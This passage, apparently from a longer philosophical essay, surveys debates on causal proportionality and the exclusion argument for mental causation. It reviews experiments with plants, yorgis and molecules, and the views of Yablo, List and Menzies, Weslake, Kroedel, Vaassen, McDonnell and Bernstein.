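If all brands of cigarette are equally harmful, the contrast for lung cancer is higher for smoking than for smoking one particular brand, because smokers of other brands also get cancer. The contrast is also higher for smoking than for inhaling fumes, because fumes such as steam are harmless.

In their first experiment, 96 students in Los Angeles imagined applying for a job with a gardener. They saw how many plants in each group of ten had bloomed after receiving a certain substance. Pictures showed the substances as coloured shapes. For half of the students, cool colours made most plants bloom and warm colours did not. For the other half, irregular shapes did and regular shapes did not. Narrower and wider categories also predicted blooming, but less well:

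| Category | Contrast when colour mattered | Contrast when shape mattered |
|---|---|---|
| One shade, or one variant of a shape | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| One colour, or one type of shape | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Warm or cool, or regular or irregular | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Any colour, or any shape | 0.44 | 0.26 |

The students then sorted new sets of three substances according to what caused blooming. One substance had an unfamiliar warm colour. The students could group it with a substance of exactly the same shape or with one of a different warm colour. Of those who had learned that colour mattered, 56% chose the other warm colour and 42% the matching shape. In a similar test with an unfamiliar irregular shape, 69% of those who had learned that shape mattered chose another irregular shape, and 25% chose a substance of exactly the same colour.

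When Lien and Cheng asked 20 other students to sort the pictures by similarity, none began by separating warm from cool colours or regular from irregular shapes, so these categories were not simply the obvious ones.

The students also learned that four out of five plants in a distant country had bloomed after receiving a new substance, which was warm in colour and irregular in shape. The change of country could have been responsible for the blooming. Lien and Cheng asked the students to predict whether most plants in the gardener's own yard would bloom if given the substance, on a scale from −4 (certainly not) to 4 (certainly). Among those who had sorted the substance as predicted, the students who had learned about shape gave averages well above zero, while those who had learned about colour gave averages close to zero or below it. A second experiment, in which 56 students judged pairs of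 substances given together, also supported the theory.

This is good evidence that people generalise from causes roughly in line with proportionality. It also counts against a purely conversational explanation, because the students were sorting pictures and predicting what plants would do, not choosing what to tell someone. But Lien and Cheng did not ask them whether a narrower causal claim was false. A student who grouped all the irregular shapes together could still have agreed that one specific shape made a plant bloom.

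In 2021, Woodward knew of no study that had simply asked people about the sentences on red and scarlet. Hitchcock adds in *Proportionality and Causal Dependence* that experiments like Lien and Cheng's do not show whether people represent a cause separately from the rule connecting it to its effect. If they do, they could remember that a target was scarlet and also know that any red would have worked.

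### Yorgis and their molecules

Blanchard, Murray and Lombrozo (2021) tested competing causes more directly in *Experiments on causal exclusion*. They invented a plant called a yorgi that gives lizards a harmless condition called arteritis, in which small tears form in the arteries. Some participants read that all yorgis consist of alpha-molecules, and others that yorgis can consist of either alpha-molecules or beta-molecules, which damage the arteries in different ways. In both versions, a lizard eats a yorgi made of alpha-molecules and gets arteritis. The first two experiments also used a similar story about rocks.

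In the first experiment, 68 participants chose whether the plant caused arteritis because it was a yorgi or because it was made of alpha-molecules. Most chose the molecules when all yorgis had the same kind, but participants showed no significant preference when there were two kinds. Knowing that other molecules would also have caused arteritis made people more likely to choose the general answer, as proportionality predicts, but many still chose the specific one.

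In the second experiment, 322 participants could also say that both answers were true. The researchers varied the wording of the question. These are the results for participants who read about two kinds of molecule or particle and agreed that a yorgi or rock is nothing more than what it is made of:

| Wording | Only the general kind | Only what it is made of | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Made the difference" | 22.6% | 22.6% | 54.8% |
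| "Caused" | 20.0% | 10.0% | 70.0% |
| "Physically produced" | 9.7% | 12.9% | 77.4% |

Even when the question was about what made the difference, which is the notion List and Menzies use, most participants accepted both answers.

The third experiment, with 218 participants, distinguished a general effect from a specific one. In one version, arteritis also came in two forms. Alpha-molecules stretched the artery linings, while beta-molecules made tiny holes in them. A lizard ate a yorgi made of beta-molecules and got tiny holes. Participants judged what had caused the arteritis and what had caused the holes. The 106 people who read this version answered as follows:

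| Effect | Only its being a yorgi | Only its molecules | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arteritis | 17 (16%) | 29 (27%) | 60 (57%) |
| Tiny holes | 4 (4%) | 72 (68%) | 30 (28%) |

The holes correspond to the exact movement of the woman's face, and the arteritis corresponds to her wince. Participants mostly agreed with Yablo that the general property did not cause the specific effect, since another yorgi would have stretched the arteries instead. But they mostly accepted that the molecules caused the arteritis, although other molecules would have caused it too. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that people may object more to causes that are not sufficient for an effect than to causes that are not necessary for it. The same asymmetry appears in the cancellation test and in Vaassen's half of the principle.

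Participants might instead have matched molecules with tiny holes because they expected causes and effects to be at the same level. Samuel Johnson and Frank Keil found in 2014 that people expect this when they do not know how things are connected. But this expectation would not explain why so many participants also accepted the molecules as a cause of arteritis.

Kinney and Lombrozo cite a 2013 study by Joseph Williams and colleagues that bears on the disjunctions that trouble Weslake. Participants who had to explain why things belonged to certain categories tended to rely on a single feature that fitted most cases, even when an ugly disjunction fitted all of them. This suggests that people stop generalising before they reach such disjunctions, but not that they are right to stop.

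### From judgements to causes

The yorgi results are awkward for anyone who defends the strict principle by appealing to common sense. If people find the sentence about scarlet false, they should also find the claim about alpha-molecules false, but most participants called it true. As Blanchard and colleagues acknowledge, a theory of causation can conflict with ordinary judgements and still be right if there are other reasons to accept it. List and Menzies, for example, rely mainly on the usefulness of difference-makers in science and everyday life.

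The questions in the yorgi experiments also do not clearly separate causation from explanation. Participants decided whether a plant caused arteritis "because it is a yorgi" or "because it is made of alpha-molecules", and a reviewer suggested that they may have been judging which answer explained the illness. Weslake had raised the same problem in 2013, noting that the existing evidence, including Lien and Cheng's experiments, could not show whether proportionality constrains causal judgement or explanatory judgement.

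Asking people to rate causes on a scale would help only partly, because a lower rating need not mean that people deny that something is a cause. In *What Explains Causal Selection?*, Woodward discusses an experiment in which a professor and a member of staff each take a pen from a secretary's desk, leaving none to write down an important message. Only staff are allowed to take pens. Participants rate the professor's action as more of a cause, although both actions were needed for the problem to arise.

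Woodward contrasts this with unpublished experiments by Patricia Cheng and colleagues on pre-emption, as in the case of Suzy and Billy. People give the event that produces the effect the highest possible rating and its rival zero. If they gave scarlet a rating near zero, that would suggest they think the sentence is false. A middling rating would fit either of the other readings. To distinguish those two, researchers could keep the facts about Sophie the same and change the listener. The preference should persist if it reflects the quality of the explanation, but may not if it reflects what a particular listener needs to hear.

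Proportionality is harder to test with pains and brain states than with plants. Blanchard and colleagues avoided them because many people may not believe that mental states are physical, in which case the exclusion problem does not arise for them in the usual form. *The Mind and the Brain Are Equal* (Valtonen and Cimpian, 2019) also reports five experiments in which people expected interventions on the brain to affect the mind more than the reverse. Someone with this expectation might name the brain state as the cause of a wince however specifically it was described. To isolate the effect of proportionality, a study would have to vary how many different brain states could have produced the same pain and the same wince, while keeping the rest of the story fixed.

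## Does proportionality defeat the exclusion argument?

Yablo makes two claims to defend the view that the woman's pain causes her wince. The first is that the pain and her brain state, P, do not compete as causes, because P is a more specific version of the pain. The pain can therefore be relevant even though P is sufficient for the wince. The second is that the pain is a better candidate for the cause than P because it is more proportional to the wince. The two claims are easy to confuse because Sophie's pecking illustrates both, but they bear on different premises of the exclusion argument.

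The claim about competition is an objection to the exclusion premise. Anyone who accepts this claim can allow that P also caused the wince, and can ignore proportionality.

The effect of the proportionality claim on the exclusion argument depends on how strict the claim is. If only proportional candidates are causes, P did not cause the wince, because it contained far more detail than the wince required. This challenges closure, which requires the wince to have a sufficient physical cause. If proportionality is only a reason to prefer one candidate to another, as Yablo held in 1992, it contradicts none of the argument's premises. It is then useful only against an opponent who has already given up the exclusion premise and still favours P.

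So the claim about competition does not need proportionality. Proportionality could answer the exclusion argument without that claim only if it were a strict requirement on causes and only causes could exclude other causes. P would then not be a cause, so it could not exclude the pain. But Yablo's exclusion premise requires only that P be sufficient for the wince, which it is even if it is too detailed to be the cause. Saying that red caused Sophie's peck although scarlet was sufficient does not help, because a defender of the premise will deny that red was a cause. The best evidence against the defender is the conviction that redness mattered to Sophie, which people have without any definition of proportionality.

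### What is left for the pain to do?

An opponent can therefore restate the argument without relying on the word "cause":

1. In the circumstances, P guaranteed the wince.
2. If one state guarantees an effect, no state distinct from it contributes anything to that effect.
3. The pain is distinct from P.
4. So the pain contributed nothing to the wince, even if it is more proportional to the wince than P is.

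In *Overdetermination Underdetermined*, Bernstein has a similar worry. She accepts that Yablo's view is consistent with closure, since a physical event still determines every effect, but she does not find its picture of mental causation "causally satisfying".

Premise 2 counts equally against P, since the pain also guaranteed the wince, but an opponent who regards P as more basic may not be persuaded. P also guarantees very little if we remove the words "in the circumstances". Vaassen and Kroedel both cite Barry Loewer's point that a state guarantees a later event only if it includes everything that could influence that event. Influences can travel at up to the speed of light, so to guarantee what will happen one second later, whatever is going on elsewhere, a state must include everything within about 300,000 km, which is most of the way to the Moon. In Kroedel's example, a powerful laser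 a light-second away could destroy a dart in flight before it hits a balloon.

P is a minute part of any state that strictly guarantees the wince. If such a state made everything else irrelevant, it would make P irrelevant too. The opponent can reasonably reply that P is part of the larger state and does not compete with it, but Yablo says the same about the pain and P. The cases differ, because P is part of the larger state as a battle is part of a war, while the pain is supposed to be part of P as red is part of scarlet. Even so, the opponent has admitted that a state can guarantee an effect without making its own parts irrelevant. Premise 2 is then false as it stands, and the opponent has to explain why it should still hold for the pain.

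Perhaps the opponent was thinking of causation as production. On this view, P produced the wince by passing energy or something similar along the nerves, which left nothing for the pain to produce. Weslake, in *Difference-making, Closure, and Exclusion*, attributes Kim's confidence in exclusion to a similar conception of causation.

Kroedel points out in *The Exclusion Problem* that muscles do not fit the view that a sufficient cause has to transfer something to its effect. When a nerve triggers a muscle, it causes a release of calcium, which unblocks the sites where two proteins, myosin and actin, bind. The calcium transfers nothing to the contraction. So on this view, the firing of the woman's neurons was no more a sufficient cause of the wince than her pain was.

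Vaassen adds that if a sweater's being red and its being scarlet have the same physical realisation, one transfers energy exactly when the other does. A theory of causation as transfer therefore gives us no reason to count the sweater's being scarlet, but not its being red, as a cause.

The same objection therefore applies to the restated argument as to the original, but it comes from the claim about competition. Proportionality helps describe what the pain contributed, since the wince depended on the woman being in pain and not on the exact timing of her neurons. This will not satisfy an opponent who wants the pain to supply additional causal force, but the redness of Sophie's target did not supply any either.

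### Does closure survive?

Bennett (2024) prefers the name "completeness" to "closure" in *Emergence Exclusion and the Proper Subset of Powers Strategy*, because "closure" suggests that physical effects have only physical causes. The exclusion argument needs only the weaker claim that physical effects always have some physical cause.

Weslake shows that this weaker claim can still mean two things. It can mean that every event for which some property is causally sufficient has a causally sufficient physical property. Or it can mean that every event with a cause has a physical cause. These come apart only if a property can be causally sufficient for an effect without causing it. That sounds odd, but List and Menzies are committed to it. On their account, if the pain would have made the woman wince through a slightly different realiser, P was not a cause of the wince, although it was sufficient.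 Their view and Weslake's differ as follows:

| Principle | List and Menzies | Weslake |
|---|---|---|
| If P is sufficient for an effect, no distinct property that supervenes on P causes it. | Reject | Reject |
| P and a distinct property that supervenes on it never both cause the same effect. | Reject, but only because of special cases | Reject |
| Every event with a causally sufficient property has a causally sufficient physical one. | Can accept | Accept |
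| Every event with a cause has a physical cause. | Must reject | Accept |
| Whatever is causally sufficient for an effect causes it. | Must reject | Accept |

Weslake thinks that the evidence for closure supports physical causes and not merely physical guarantees. But List and Menzies may not have to give up as much as the table suggests. They deny that the detailed realiser is a cause, which leaves room for a less detailed physical one. In the monkey example, this could be the aggregate pattern of firing. Closure for causes fails only if no physical property at a suitable level made the difference. However, the easier such a property is to find, the more likely it is that some neural property is as proportional to the wince as the pain is.

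Weslake prefers to keep closure in both senses and change the account of difference-making. If we extend List and Menzies's idea to variables with several values, a cause makes a difference only if every relevant alternative to it would have changed the effect. Weslake requires only that some alternative would have changed it. Suppose a plant survives with a moderate amount of water but dies with none or too much, and it gets none. The lack of water made no difference by the stricter standard, because overwatering would also have killed the plant, but it did make a difference by Weslake's, because moderate watering would have saved it.

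Weslake also argues that, by this standard, anything causally sufficient is a cause. Suppose that in a deterministic causal model the wince occurs whenever P does, whatever values the other variables take. If the model also allows cases without a wince, P must be absent in them. So some alternative to P leads to no wince when the other variables take suitable values. According to Weslake, this is enough to make P a cause under the leading interventionist theories, including Woodward's.

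P is then a cause of the wince, and so is the pain, since the woman would not have winced if nothing had hurt. This refutes the exclusion principle without making proportionality a condition on causation. The disadvantage is that almost anything counts as a cause. For example, the target's being coloured caused Sophie to peck, because she would have ignored a colourless one.

Interventionist theories require that each variable in a causal model can be set independently of the others. In *Exclusion Excluded*, Weslake describes how this requirement helps to explain why the pain and P are not rival causes. Nobody could produce P while keeping the woman free of pain, so the pain and P cannot be variables in the same model. On these theories, something is a cause if at least one model represents it as a cause, so the pain and P can both be causes even though no model contains the two together.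 Weslake concludes that the best version of interventionism makes the exclusion principle false, but that in doing so it reveals a weakness in the theory.

### McDonnell's objection to strict proportionality

McDonnell argues in *Causal Exclusion and the Limits of Proportionality* that requiring causes to be proportional is a "bug" in the theories of List and Menzies and of Zhong. List, Menzies and Zhong defend mental causes with theories of causation that they consider plausible on other grounds, and they rely on Woodward's work for much of that plausibility. But Woodward's original theory did not require causes to be proportional, and in 2015 he explicitly denied that they must be. So the success of his theory in other cases is not evidence for the requirement that List, Menzies and Zhong use against the exclusion argument.

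McDonnell also argues that the requirement makes a theory of causation worse, because such a theory rejects many everyday causal claims. If a dog's bark wakes a baby, for example, a strict theory implies that the bark was not the cause, since any other loud noise would have woken the baby too.

List and Menzies could reply that the waking did depend on the bark, since the house would have been quiet without it. But in Sophie's case they assume that the trainers would have replaced the scarlet target with another red one, although nothing in the story implies this, and McDonnell sees no reason to treat the bark differently. A strict theorist could instead accept that most ordinary causal claims are false but convenient. However, philosophers test theories of causation against ordinary examples, so a theory that rejects most of them loses much of its support.

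Pre-emption makes the problem worse. In the case where Billy would have thrown if Suzy had not, Lewis counted her throw as a cause by dividing the process into two steps. The rock passed through a certain point because Suzy threw it, and the window broke because the rock passed through that point, since by then Billy was not going to throw. Each step is proportional if Billy's rock would have taken another path. But Suzy's throw is not proportional to the breaking of the window, so a strict theorist cannot conclude from the two steps that she caused it.

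Zhong would get the right answer if he held fixed that Billy does not throw. But McDonnell argues that Zhong cannot consistently do this, because Zhong allows crimson to replace scarlet when he asks whether scarlet made a difference to Sophie's peck.

These cases are good evidence against a strict proportionality requirement, and they limit the use of proportionality against the exclusion argument. A strict requirement rules out P as a cause, but it also rules out the bark and Suzy's throw. If proportionality is only a preference, the bark and the throw can be causes, but so can P. Touborg's proposal to relativise causation to a set of candidates does not avoid this problem, because we can make the bark a cause by leaving loud noises in general out of the set, and P a cause by leaving out the pain.

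McDonnell keeps proportionality as a mark of good causal explanations. On this reading, proportionality cannot answer the exclusion argument, which is about causes. McDonnell suggests that all causal truths might reduce to those of fundamental physics even though our causal explanations do not. McDonnell also suggests that people who want to defend the mind should ask whether exclusion threatens anything they care about.

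It seems to threaten something Douglas cares about when he points his finger. He wants his decision to move the finger, and would probably not be content if the decision merely featured in the best explanation of the movement. Even that explanatory role may be threatened. Weslake assumes in *Exclusion Excluded* that everything cited in a causal explanation is a cause. If so, the pain cannot causally explain the wince unless it is one of the wince's causes. This doesn't count against Yablo's claim about competition, which allows both the pain and P to be causes.

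### The half that Vaassen keeps

Vaassen accepts the half of the proportionality principle that says a cause must be enough for its effect, but rejects the half that says the cause must be required for the effect. He acknowledges that only the half he rejects can block the exclusion argument.

The physical state that strictly guarantees Sophie's peck one second later specifies every particle within 300,000 km. A slightly more general state would require only that the target be red, without specifying its physical makeup, and leave everything else the same. Sophie would still have pecked, so the more general state screens off the original one. If causes must be required for their effects, the original state is not a cause, and closure, stated in terms of causes, is probably false. If causes need only be enough for their effects, irrelevant detail does not disqualify the original state. Closure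 can then be true, and red is again at risk of being excluded as a cause.

Vaassen thinks exclusion is false for a different reason. Dougie put on his hat both because his calendar showed a Friday and because it showed a weekday, and these causes do not seem to compete. Perhaps the pain and P can both be causes in the same way. Vaassen says a full defence would need more argument, and refers to other philosophers for it. The suggestion is close to Yablo's claim about competition, and raises the same question of whether pains are related to brain states as weekdays are to Fridays.

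The half of the proportionality principle that Vaassen keeps still limits which effects the pain can have. Some philosophers hold that a mental state automatically shares the effects of its realiser. Dougie's boots, which he wears only on Fridays, are a counterexample to the general form of this claim. On Vaassen's view, a mental state counts as a cause only if it screens off the more specific states that underlie it. Unlike Weslake's weaker standard, this requirement also avoids counting the target's being coloured as a cause of Sophie's peck.

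The woman's pain therefore has to screen off the exact state of her brain and every chemical, biological and neurological state of intermediate detail, such as c-fibre firing. Vaassen thinks experiments could in principle show whether it does, so a principle that philosophers introduced to defend mental causes could turn out to exclude some of them.

### Can the pain and the brain state overdetermine the wince?

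By the usual test, the pain (M) and P overdetermined the wince (E) only if (M & ¬P) □→ E and (P & ¬M) □→ E are both true. Karen Bennett's 2003 version, as Bernstein presents it, also requires that neither be vacuously true. Given supervenience, P cannot occur without M, so the second conditional is vacuous. On this version, then, the pain and P did not overdetermine the wince, even if both caused it.

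One might object that c-fibres could fire without causing pain if a surgeon had disconnected them from the rest of the nervous system. According to Kroedel, Bennett holds that the firing needs the same additions to guarantee the pain as it needs to have its effect. If P is the firing alone, P could occur without the pain, but then the woman would not wince, so the second conditional is false. If P includes the connections, the conditional is vacuous again. Other philosophers have criticised Bennett's claim that the two additions are the same.

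Bernstein's counterexample to Bennett's test is an alarm that sounds if it detects either the chemical dichromate or anything orange. She assumes that dichromate is necessarily orange. Someone brings some near the alarm, and it sounds. Since dichromate could not be present without something orange, the test implies that the chemical and the colour did not overdetermine the alarm's sounding. Yet each was sufficient to set it off, and they seem to be separate causes.

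One could doubt that dichromate has to be orange, because it might have had another colour under different laws of nature. A different example avoids this doubt. Suppose an alarm has one sensor for red and another for scarlet, with separate wires to a bell. When someone shows it a scarlet card, both sensors send a signal, and either signal alone would have rung the bell. Nothing can be scarlet without being red, but the ringing is clearly overdetermined. Causes at different levels can therefore overdetermine an effect, even if one guarantees the other.

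The example is also a problem for strict proportionality. The bell would have rung if the card had been red but not scarlet, so red screens off scarlet. The strict principle then implies that the card's being scarlet did not cause the bell to ring, even though the scarlet sensor was working and sent its signal.

The ringing is overdetermined because each sensor has its own wire to the bell. If someone cut one wire, the other sensor would still ring it. The woman's wince is different, since any nerve that carries the influence of her pain also carries that of P. So Bernstein's alarm is good evidence against Bennett's test, but it does not show that the pain and P are redundant in the way the two sensors are.

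Kroedel's counterfactual theory gives another reason to think that any overdetermination of the wince would be harmless. In the firing squad case, the death does not depend on either shot, but on Kroedel's account the wince depends on both the pain and the c-fibre firing. If either had been absent, the other would have been absent too, and the woman would not have winced. Both of Bennett's conditionals can still be true, because they concern more distant situations where only one of the two occurs.

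This works for c-fibre firing in general but not for the exact firing pattern, because the wince does not depend on that pattern. Kroedel treats dependence as sufficient for causation but not necessary, so the exact pattern could still count as a cause on other grounds. He also concedes that the exclusion problem is harder to solve if we state it in terms of sufficient causes. But his theory implies only that the wince depends on the pain, which does not commit him to calling the pain a sufficient cause.

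Kroedel and Schulz also try to explain why the two causes go together by appealing to grounding, the relation between a fact and whatever makes it obtain. They defend a principle that links the causal relations of a mental event to those of the physical events that ground it. Clark and Wildman, in *Grounding, mental causation, and overdetermination*, reply that this principle lacks adequate motivation. If it allowed a mental event to inherit every effect of its physical ground, it would also conflict with the example of Dougie's boots.

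Bernstein agrees that the pain and P do not occur together by coincidence, and does not mind if overdetermination is common. She objects that nobody has explained what the pain contributes. If two rocks hit a window together, it breaks with more force than it would from one, so we can say what each rock added. If the pain added force, mental causation would look suspiciously like dualism. But if removing the pain while leaving P in place would change nothing, it is hard to see why the pain counts as a cause.

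Kroedel answers that the pain contributes in that the wince depends on it, and that a cause need not add force to its effect. He imagines two idealised neurons, each able to make a third one fire. When both are active, the third fires exactly as it would with only one. The analogy is imperfect because we can remove either neuron and leave the other, but we cannot remove the pain and leave P.

Bernstein thinks we should therefore consider impossible situations in which the mental cause occurs without its physical realiser. But this seems to be more than we need. To find out whether redness mattered to Sophie, her trainers can show her different shades of red and then a green target. They do not need to know what she would do with a target that was red but had no particular shade.
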